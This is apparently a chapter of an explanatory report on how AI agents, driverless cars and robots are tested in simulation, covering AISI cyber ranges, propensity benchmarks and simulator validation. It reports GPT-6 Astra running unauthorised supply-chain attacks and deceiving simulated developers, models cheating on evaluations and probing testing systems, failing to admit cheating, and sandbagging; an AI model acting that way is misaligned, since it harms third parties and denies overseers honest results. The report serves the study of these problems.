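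Testers measure an agent's capability by telling it to do the harmful thing, and its propensity by giving it an innocent task during which it could also do the harmful thing. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 propensity tests built around "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an AI agent. Each skill came from a public marketplace and contained a hidden risk, such as code that collects private data. Human experts checked that the agent could finish the user's job without doing anything unsafe, so that it never had to act unsafely to obey the user.

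Next, the tester builds a replica of the target. For a cyber range, the tester installs the operating systems, databases and login software that a company would use. The tester then usually plants weaknesses, such as an out-of-date program or a password left in a file, which together form a route to the goal. Liu and colleagues needed a replica of one person's computer, so they filled a home folder with invented passwords, preferences and temporary files. The fake passwords and account numbers had the same format as real ones.

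The replica also needs stand-ins for outside services, because an agent may try to send an email, change a website or upload a file. Liu and colleagues replaced every such service with a small local program that gives a fixed reply and records what the agent sent. A stand-in for a file-sharing site, for example, can report a successful upload even though the file never left the machine.

The tester then needs a marker that proves success. In AISI's cyber tests, as in other capture-the-flag exercises, this is the hidden flag. A flag of ten random letters and digits has more than 3,600 trillion possible values (36¹⁰), so an agent that produces the right one has almost certainly found it somewhere. Long tasks also need intermediate markers, or an agent that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that fails at the first. In a propensity test, the evidence is the stand-in's record that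 the agent attempted the unsafe action.

Software records each command the agent issues and each response it receives. After the test, the tester restores every machine to its original state, because any leftover changes may give the next agent a head start. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used the progress a different model had left behind, which saved it time and money.

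Testers should try out a test before using it. Liu and colleagues ran each task with a standard agent and read the results to check that the task worked from start to finish, that the agent reached the risky decision, and that it could still finish the task safely. They revised and reran tasks that failed these checks.

### Three ways to respond to an agent

The virtual environment has to respond to each action the agent takes. Real programs can produce the responses, the tester can write them in advance, or a language model can make them up during the test.

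| Design | Best use | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Real software on an isolated network | Measuring capability | Mistakes in the setup and missing defences |
| Scripted tools with prepared answers | Measuring propensity under fixed conditions | Actions that nobody prepared for |
| Tools imitated by a language model | Searching widely for risky behaviour | Answers that real software would not give |

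#### Real software

Real programs respond correctly even when the agent does something the tester never imagined, so a new attack succeeds or fails for the same reasons it would outside the test. This makes using real software the best way to measure what an agent can do to a computer system.

It is also the slowest to build. One of AISI's ranges took five months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. With so many parts, builders can easily leave open access that should be closed, or break something the agent needs. Because the attacks are real, a gap in the isolation can also let them reach outside systems.

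#### Scripted tools

When an agent's tools are scripted, its actions have no real effect. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones, along with 53 imitation tools, including a web search and a command line. The researchers prepared realistic answers for each task and corrected them by hand. During the test, software picked the answer that fit the agent's request and saved it so that later steps could build on it.

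A script gives every agent the same prepared answers, which makes comparisons fair and tests cheap to run. But it can't show whether a new attack would work, because its author decided beforehand what would happen. An agent that tries something unexpected may get a nonsensical answer and then fail for a reason unrelated to its abilities.

Such failures can look like good behaviour. Some models refused more of the long harmful tasks than the short ones, and Ma and colleagues think this is because the long tasks were too hard for them and their failures counted as refusals. This seems to be at most part of the explanation, because all eight models refused more often when the researchers made the tasks easier by supplying the right tool for each step. One version of Qwen3 went from refusing 27% of harmful tasks to 70%. Ma and colleagues suggest that having to choose tools makes models less cautious,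 but being given a suspicious tool may also have made the harm easier to recognise.

Some tests mix real and scripted parts. In *OpenSkillRisk*, the agent works with real files and runs real commands, and only the outside services are scripted. The safest combination of model and software, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, took an unsafe action in 17% of tasks. The least safe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI, did so in 53%. These figures probably overstate how often the agents would misbehave in ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues chose dangerous skills and revised the tasks until the tasks exposed the risk.

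#### Tools that a language model imitates

Writing a script for every tool takes a long time. In 2023, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published ToolEmu, which avoids this by having the language model GPT-4 imitate the tools. The tester only has to describe what each tool does. When the agent sends a command, GPT-4 reads the description and the earlier commands, then writes a plausible reply from the tool. In a second mode, it also invents circumstances in which a mistake would do serious harm. A separate program, also based on a language model, judges whether the agent behaved safely.

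With ToolEmu, Ruan and colleagues tested agents on 36 sets of tools in 144 situations without building any of the tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would also be failures in reality, and that the rest were false alarms.

More recent systems also simulate the people in the scenario. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model to write both the user's messages and the tools' outputs, and another to score the resulting conversation. A tester can describe a situation in a sentence or two and have results the same day.

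The imitated tools can give inconsistent output, for example by listing a file that the agent deleted ten steps earlier. They are also unsuitable for measuring hacking ability, because no program runs. If the agent tries to exploit a flaw, the imitating model has to predict whether the attempt would work, so the result depends on how accurate that prediction is as well as on the agent's ability. This matters less when testing propensity, because an agent that tries to delete a company's records has shown that it is willing to do so, even if the records don't exist.

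### The Last Ones

AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" because capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to combine many. The range uses the first design, real software on a simulated company network with several machines. The agent starts with access to the network and a copy of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools.

The agent's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones that the scoring software uses to measure progress. The agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move from one machine to another, and take a program apart to see how it works.

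AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the whole range. This is a judgment rather than the average time of people who completed the range, so it gives only a rough idea of the difficulty.

The first model to complete the attack was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Each success took all 32 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps across its attempts.

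In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The increase from the earlier version's three successes could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would be split at least this unevenly 37% of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, gives better evidence of improvement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before.

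The earlier failure on Cooling Tower also shows how hard it is to interpret a failed run. AISI built the range to test attacks on industrial machinery, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office computers on the way there. The run therefore gave little evidence of how well the model could attack the machinery.

These scores may still understate what the models can do. AISI stopped each run after 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of words that language models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

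#### What the range leaves out

The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks many of the security tools that a real company would use. An agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. It also starts inside the network, whereas a real attacker would first have to get in. For these reasons, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

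Defenders could greatly reduce the success rate. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of leading someone to notice the agent and shut it out, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would finish, and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. A careful agent might avoid detection, but when nobody responds to alarms on the range, the agent has no reason to be careful and the tester can't find out whether it could be. RAND's researchers also call for tests with active defenders.

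### A range with no planted route

AISI later built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does secret commercial research. The office staff, the network's managers and the researchers have separate groups of Windows computers and accounts. The agent has to obtain the "hash" of the research network's main administrator password. This is a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores, and an attacker can often use it in place of the password. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences.

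Nobody deliberately built a route to this goal into the environment, so reaching it is more impressive than exploiting weaknesses that the tester left for the agent. Failure is also harder to interpret, because there may be no route.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the results as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. If a model succeeds in 12 out of 12 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on the range is above 78%.

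AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the task. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its typical successful run cost $168.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted | None planted |
| Automatic defences | Few | Several, including software that looks for attacks on each computer |
| People responding to the attack | None | None |
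| Best result | 6 of 10 (newer Claude Mythos Preview) | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a wrongly configured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. This makes the runs weak evidence that the models could get in, though they are still good evidence of what the models can do once inside. AISI plans to fix the mistake and run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network.

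Zero Energy also lacked some protections that companies have. A Windows feature that makes login details harder to steal was off because it didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The software was missing recent security updates, and no security team was watching.

Some of the other omissions could make the range easier or harder to attack than a real network. It had no cloud services, no forgotten old equipment and no staff, so an attacker had no careless employees to exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

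### An attack that nobody requested

In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker hides harmful code in software that other people will install. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had attempted such attacks in simulations without authorisation. The model was supposed to carry out a security test, but it attacked software outside the test's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs ended in a completed attack, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

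Testers could not responsibly run this experiment on real software, because almost three in ten runs would have put harmful code into programs used by people who had not agreed to a test. The model also deceived the simulated developers in the process. In a simulation, AISI could let each attack finish to see whether it succeeded, turn off the filters that normally block this kind of activity, and repeat the test with different instructions.

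One change was to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still completed an attack occasionally. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. In some of those runs, it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Unclear instructions may therefore explain some of the attacks, but not all.

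The experiment measures propensity, because nobody asked for the attacks. However, completing an attack also takes capability, and an agent that tries and fails scores zero, just like an agent that never tries, so GPT-5.5's score doesn't prove that it was better behaved than the newer models. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in various kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the other two, which suggests that its higher score reflects more than skill. AISI considers the main limitation of the results to be that a model may have acted differently if it noticed that the environment was simulated.

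### Reading the logs

A program that checks for a flag doesn't show how the agent got it, so testers read the *transcript*, the full record of a run. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a transcript's contents, including the original instructions, the agent's comments and every tool use. A transcript can run to dozens of pages, and a set of tests produces thousands of transcripts.

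#### Passes that don't count

An agent may pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating in its cyber tests tried to cheat at least sometimes. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Some models searched the internet for the solution. Others attacked a machine that wasn't the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

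Many of these attempts to cheat fail. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated them. But this checking takes time and can't always make a result usable. AISI says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

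#### Failures that don't count

A model may fail a task because of a broken tool, a missing file or a machine that never started. AISI once set a model a task that was impossible because of a configuration error. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the model lacked the skill. The transcript showed that the model had persistently tried to cheat, even running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system.

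Such errors can also distort measurements of propensity. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that, in a separate set of tests, misconfigurations led agents to believe wrongly that the task had no permitted solution. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, although it says this doesn't fully explain what the agents did. A misconfigured test may therefore make an agent look both less able and more dangerous than it is.

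A tester who corrects only the errors that make an agent look too capable will underestimate it. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs, but the transcripts show that it copied the answer in 10 of the passes and that a tool crashed in 20 of the failures. Excluding all 30 faulty runs gives a score of 30 out of 70, or 43%, close to the original 40%. Excluding only the runs with copied answers gives 30 out of 90, or 33%, and excluding only the runs with tool crashes gives 40 out of 80, or 50%.

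It also isn't clear that the copied answers should be left out. Counting them as failures would give 30 out of 80, or 38%. But an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly without it, and the only way to find out is to remove the shortcut and run the test again.

#### Who reads them

Testers can't feasibly check thousands of long transcripts by hand, so the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses language models to search them for cheating. AISI does the same, and tested its automatic reviewer on examples of cheating that people had already found. The reviewer can still miss cases, so AISI treats its cheating rates as minimum figures.

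Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't work well. The models in AISI's study didn't consistently admit to it, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning wasn't a much better guide, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Automatic reviewers also judge whether an agent behaved safely. *OpenSkillRisk* used GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini to evaluate every run, including runs by the same model. As an agent, that model took unsafe actions in 39% of tasks, so it may overlook the same risks when reviewing other agents. Giving the reviewer the stand-ins' records reduces this problem, since it can check what the agent sent instead of having to recognise the danger itself.

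## How are simulators for vehicles and robots checked against reality?

A cyber range runs real software, but a driving simulator imitates the physical car and its surroundings. Its programmers have to specify how the tyres grip, what rain does to the camera image and how other drivers behave, and they can get any of these wrong. Carmakers still rely on simulators because test-driving would take far too long to show how often a car would kill someone.

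### Why test-driving isn't enough

One driving test can show that a learner or a driverless car has the basic skills, but RAND points out that it wouldn't measure the car's safety, because serious crashes are so rare. In 2015, American roads had 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles driven.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. This is the formula for an agent that fails every run, with deaths in place of successes. Setting it to 5% gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

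$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the distance the test requires. That distance depends on the rate of deaths from human driving, but not enough to make the test practical. It is 267 million miles at the 2015 rate and would be 230 million at a rate of 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

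Even a much safer car could easily fail this test:

| Car's death rate | Chance of driving 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 74% |

After one death, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles in total, without a second death, to support the same claim. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on nearly 100 deaths.

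Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a car would need to drive only about 3.8 million miles without an injury to show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do. But a low injury rate may not mean a low death rate, because a car that avoids most low-speed collisions could still be unusually bad at seeing pedestrians at night.

Fleets are now large enough to cover these distances. CTV News reports an estimate that China and the United States together had 8,000 robotaxis in 2025. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in less than a year. But those cars belong to competing companies and run different software, so their combined record doesn't show that any one system is safe. A company also can't use this evidence to decide whether to put its first cars on the road, and a major software update may make the old record a poor guide to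 the new version.

### Making rare encounters common

Most miles are uneventful, both on the road and in a faithful simulation. To save time, testers can make dangerous encounters much more common in the simulation than in reality, then correct for the difference when calculating the crash rate. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in 1% of these encounters and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then one per million trips, so a tester who simulates 10,000 ordinary trips has only a 1% chance of seeing a crash.

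The tester instead makes half of the simulated trips include a cut-in. Of 10,000 trips, about 5,000 now have one and about 50 end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight equal to the real frequency of its encounter divided by the simulated frequency, here 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The general formula is:

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

In this formula, cᵢ is 1 if trip i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, p(xᵢ) is how often that trip's encounter happens on real roads, and q(xᵢ) is how often the simulator produces it. The example gives 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one crash per million trips, which is the right answer. An ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes.

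The estimated crash rate is accurate only if the tester knows how often each situation occurs on real roads. If cut-ins happen on one trip in 5,000 rather than the assumed one in 10,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, however many trips the tester simulates.

Encounters that the tester overlooks cause a different problem. Suppose a deer runs into the road on one real trip in 1,000, but on only one simulated trip in 100,000. There is a 90% chance that no deer appears in 10,000 simulated trips, and then the estimate includes no deer crashes. If one does appear and the car hits it, that single crash has a weight of 100 and raises the estimated crash rate to 1 in 100. If the simulator never produces deer, weighting cannot correct the estimate.

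#### Teaching the other cars to be dangerous

Real traffic involves many vehicles moving at once, so a tester can't easily list every dangerous encounter. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that trains the simulated drivers of surrounding cars to create such encounters. These drivers usually behave like the people in recorded traffic, but at critical moments they are more likely to make a risky move, such as pulling out in front of the car under test.

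The training was difficult because almost every moment of driving is irrelevant to safety. Feng and colleagues removed the irrelevant moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together, so the program learned only from situations where its choice could matter. They then ran a real automated car on test tracks while its computer responded to simulated traffic. They reported that the method estimated crash rates between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

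The reweighted result is correct for the traffic model the researchers started with, but real traffic may differ. The same year, Xintao Yan and colleagues worked on this problem by building a traffic model that reproduces normal driving as well as how often crashes and near misses happen.

The choice of risky moves also depends on a guess about which situations the car handles badly. If the guess is wrong, the simulator runs too many encounters that the car handles easily, and the estimate takes longer to stabilize. In 2024, Jingxuan Yang and colleagues proposed combining several guesses and adjusting their weights to suit the car as test results come in.

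### Comparing the simulator with a test track

Engineers can check a simulator's accuracy by running the same encounter in the simulator and on a test track. A real car never starts at exactly the planned speed and distance, so they usually adjust the simulated run to match what happened on the track, then compare the two recordings moment by moment. They should make the final comparison on encounters they didn't use to adjust the simulator, because a simulator tuned to match ten track runs may still be inaccurate for another run.

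A small average error can hide a serious mistake. A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration a stops in this distance once the brakes take hold:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a simulator assumes a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, but the real tyres allow only 7. From 50 km/h, the simulated car stops in 12.1 metres and the real car in 13.8. Both cars stop in time if a pedestrian is 20 metres away when braking begins, but if the pedestrian is 13 metres away, the simulated car stops and the real one hits the pedestrian at about 12 km/h.

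The engineers would therefore learn most from track tests in which the car only just stops or only just collides. If the real and simulated cars both stopped in a hundred easy runs, the results would agree perfectly but wouldn't reveal the simulator's fault.

A simulator can also be accurate for one part of the car and wrong for another. It may calculate braking well but draw pedestrians too clearly, so the car's cameras detect them earlier than they would in reality. Engineers can check each part separately, but they also need to test the whole car, because a late detection does more harm when the car brakes slowly.

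These comparisons could eventually allow simulations to replace some of the physical tests that regulators require. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) describes work towards this for driver-assistance systems, which help human drivers without replacing them. It describes physical tests as accurate but costly, slow and hard to extend to many situations.

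### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for vehicles that drive without human help. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer has to show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that its system is well designed and obeys traffic law. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring the vehicles after they go on sale.

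These kinds of evidence can make up for some of one another's weaknesses. A simulator can cover thousands of encounters, and track tests can check whether it reproduces the car's movements correctly. Road trials expose the car to unscripted traffic. Auditors examine whether the company has a sound way of finding and fixing hazards, and monitoring can catch problems that everyone missed before launch.

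#### Evidence that the simulator is credible

The draft rules require a manufacturer to understand its simulation software well enough to know when the results are reliable, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Regulators judge whether the test environments are suitable, and can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. A late amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

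Those limits have to be compared with the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive. A robotaxi might work only in one city, on roads below a certain speed limit and in dry weather. If the manufacturer wants to add snow, comparisons between the simulator and a dry track are weak evidence that the simulated tyres slide correctly on snow.

The manufacturer also has to decide what the simulated world should contain. In May 2026, one expert proposed counting animals as road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs, others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts agreed to discuss the definition again in July.

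#### No pass mark

The system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical standard for this. Manufacturers instead make a safety case, as in the inability argument for AI systems, and regulators assess it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on this case, the company's safety management and later monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests of the vehicle.

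This approach has an advantage over a fixed list of tests, since a manufacturer could tune its car to pass the list without making it safer in other situations. But it leaves a lot to the regulator's judgment. Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to the US road safety agency, argued that the comparison with a human driver needs objective criteria. Without them, two companies could use different models of a careful driver, and the same car might pass against only one of them.

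Consumer Reports also warned that without an independent check, the safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe. It wanted companies to report how many miles their systems drive as well as how often they crash, because ten crashes in a million miles is a rate 100 times higher than ten in 100 million.

#### Legal status

The forum approved the same technical requirements under two treaties, which have different legal effects.

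| | UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Effect | Countries that apply it accept one another's vehicle approvals | Each country decides how to put it into national law |
| Status | Takes effect in January 2027 unless too many countries object | Established on 24 June 2026 |

The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of the UN Regulation on 30 July. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

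The United States, Canada and China haven't joined the 1958 agreement, but all three supported the Global Technical Regulation. That vote didn't change their national laws. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, says that countries should start the process of adopting all or part of the text, but can instead explain in writing why they won't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, because American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. China told the forum that it was preparing a national regulation based on the text, with more detailed requirements.

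The UN group is also considering whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in its other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants still have to decide how credible a simulator must be and how large a safety margin to leave for its errors. In the braking example, requiring the simulated car to stop at least two metres short of the pedestrian would have caught the dangerous case. But the tester can choose a sensible margin only after measuring how wrong the simulator tends to be.

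### Checking simulated robots

Researchers can test a robot that picks up cups hundreds of times in the real world without hurting anyone, although someone has to reset the cup after each trial. They can therefore compare simulated and real success rates directly, which is much harder with fatal car crashes.

They usually test several control programs both in simulation and on the real robot. If the programs that do well in simulation also do well in reality, the success rates have a high correlation. Researchers also check whether the simulator puts the programs in the right order. In this invented example, it mostly does:

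| Control program | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 30% |
| C | 55% | 35% |

The correlation is 0.91, and the simulator correctly ranks A first. It puts B and C in the wrong order, but their real success rates differ by only five points, so choosing C over B would do little harm. The simulated success rates are 20 to 30 points too low, so an engineer could use the simulator to choose a program but not to estimate how often the robot will drop a cup.

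In 2024, Xuanlin Li and colleagues published SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot tests. They measure how badly a simulator misorders the programs using *mean maximum rank violation*. For each program, they find every other program that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and take the largest difference in real success rate. They then average these figures over all the programs. In the example, the figures are 0 for A and 5 points each for B and C, so the average is 3.3 points. A simulator that swapped A and C would do much worse, because their real success rates are 25 points apart.

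SIMPLER reduces errors in how a simulated robot arm moves and how the scene looks. Li and colleagues adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until the same commands moved it along nearly the same path as the real arm. They also put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the objects' surfaces to real ones. They found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance on common manipulation tasks. However, each simulation copied a particular laboratory setup, and building a new one by hand takes work.

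#### Building scenes from video

Late in 2025, Arhan Jain and colleagues introduced PolaRiS, which turns a short video of a real place into a simulated scene. The robot programs they tested had trouble with the appearance of these scenes, so the researchers trained the programs further on some simulated examples. Results in new simulated scenes then matched real performance much better than results from existing simulated tests did.

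The extra training helps the comparison but also complicates it, because the program tested in simulation is no longer quite the one that would have gone into the robot. The training could improve one program more than another and change their ranking. The researchers' comparisons with real robots suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for the programs they tested, but a new kind of program would need its own check.

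#### Letting a video model predict the result

Google DeepMind's robotics team tried a different method, also in late 2025. The team used Veo, an AI model that generates video, to predict what the robot's cameras would see after each movement, so nobody had to program the shape or weight of the objects. The researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, which covered eight versions of the company's robot program and five tasks.

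They also used Veo to create scenes in which a robot might do something unsafe, so they could look for dangerous behaviour without putting a person or a fragile object near the arm. As when a language model imitates software tools, the simulated outcome can be convincing but wrong. If the robot knocks over a glass, for example, the video model has to predict whether the glass breaks. A dangerous movement in the video is still a good reason to investigate, but a safe one is weak evidence that the robot would be safe in reality.

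### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

A tester can measure a simulator's average error and correct for it, rather than try to make the simulator perfect. To do this, the tester runs some trials both in simulation and on the real robot, with the objects in the same positions.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. The tester then runs 50 further trials in pairs. The simulated robot succeeds in 41 of them and the real one in 35, so the simulator is 12 percentage points too optimistic. Subtracting this error gives the corrected estimate:

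$$0.80 + \frac{35 - 41}{50} = 0.68$$

The 50 real trials alone give an estimate of 70%. To find out whether the corrected figure is any better, we need its *standard error*, which is the typical amount by which an estimate misses because of chance. For the real trials alone, it is 6.5 percentage points. For the corrected estimate, it depends on m, the number of pairs in which one robot succeeds and the other fails:

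$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000} + \frac{m/50 - 0.12^2}{50}}$$

The first part comes from the 1,000 simulated trials, and the second from the 50 pairs.

| Pairs that disagree | Only the simulated robot succeeds | Only the real robot succeeds | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 6.2 points |
| 16 | 11 | 5 | 7.9 points |

The corrected estimate is 68% in every row because the simulated robot succeeds six more times than the real one in each. When the simulated and real results disagree in only six trials, the simulator predicts most individual trials correctly, and the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 92 real trials. When they disagree in 16, the tester would get a more precise estimate by using only the real trials.

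Even an unlimited number of simulated trials would reduce the smallest standard error in the table only from 4.8 points to 4.6, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

The tester can avoid making the estimate worse by applying only part of the correction. If the simulator often disagrees with the real robot, the estimate should stay close to the 70% from the real trials. With the best weighting, the standard error is about 4.6 points when six pairs disagree. When 16 disagree, it is about 6.4 points, which is barely better than using the real trials alone.

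In 2025, Apurva Badithela and colleagues tested robot programs on varied objects and starting positions using a system called SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a smaller number of paired real and simulated trials. They could make equally precise claims about real performance with about 20% to 25% fewer real trials. This is a useful saving, but they still needed most of the real trials.

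#### What pairs can't correct

The 50 pairs have to be a fair sample of the conditions in the 1,000 simulated trials. If the tester pairs only easy trials, the correction may be much too small for hard ones. For example, a simulator might be accurate for a dry cup but badly wrong for a wet one, and a tester who used only dry cups would miss the error.

Pairs are also a poor way to find rare errors. If a simulator misses a failure that happens in one real trial in 1,000, that failure has a 95% chance of not appearing in any of the 50 pairs. The correction can therefore make an average success rate more accurate while still missing a rare, serious failure, such as the robot crushing someone's hand.

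Testers can safely include some dangerous encounters in paired simulated and real car tests by using foam pedestrians and soft dummy cars on a test track. These tests show whether the car's sensors and brakes work as the simulator predicts. But a foam pedestrian follows a planned path, so the comparison can't show whether the simulator correctly predicts when a real person would step into the road or jump back.

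## What if the agent knows it is being tested?

AI systems can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming them to. They pick up clues such as invented data or a tool that gives inconsistent answers. A car, by contrast, brakes for a foam pedestrian as it would for a real one unless somebody has programmed it to tell the difference.

An agent may notice the test, behave better than usual because of it, or hide an ability. Testers need to distinguish these problems because they spoil different measurements.

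Researchers call an AI system's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. This awareness does not by itself spoil a test. A learner driver knows they are being tested, and the examiner still finds out whether they can park.

If an agent behaves better when it knows it is being tested, that spoils a test of propensity but not a test of capability, which is meant to measure the agent's best performance.

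An agent can hide an ability by deliberately underperforming on a test, which is called *sandbagging*. If capable agents do this, a failed test may be no evidence that an agent lacks the ability.

Refusals can also lower a capability score, but testers can see and count them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests, includes results on 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% when they counted as right ones. The experts scored 80%, so whether Astra beat them depends on how refusals are counted. A sandbagging agent gives wrong answers that look like honest mistakes, so testers can't identify and count them in the same way.

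### Doctors and diesel cars

In a study published in 1991, Jan-Joost Rethans and colleagues sent actors with invented complaints to Dutch family doctors, who took them for ordinary patients. The same doctors also saw such cases in an examination. They followed medical standards more closely in the examination than in their own practices, and their examination results predicted their everyday work poorly.

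The examination measured what the doctors could do, while the disguised patients measured what they usually did with other people in the waiting room. These are the top two levels of Miller's pyramid. The gap between them is a difference between capability and propensity, not a result of the doctors hiding anything.

Researchers still use actors disguised as patients to test health workers. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* reports that health workers in rural China completed only 17% of the recommended questions and examinations when an actor described the symptoms of diabetes. Most still identified the disease, but only about a third gave the correct treatment.

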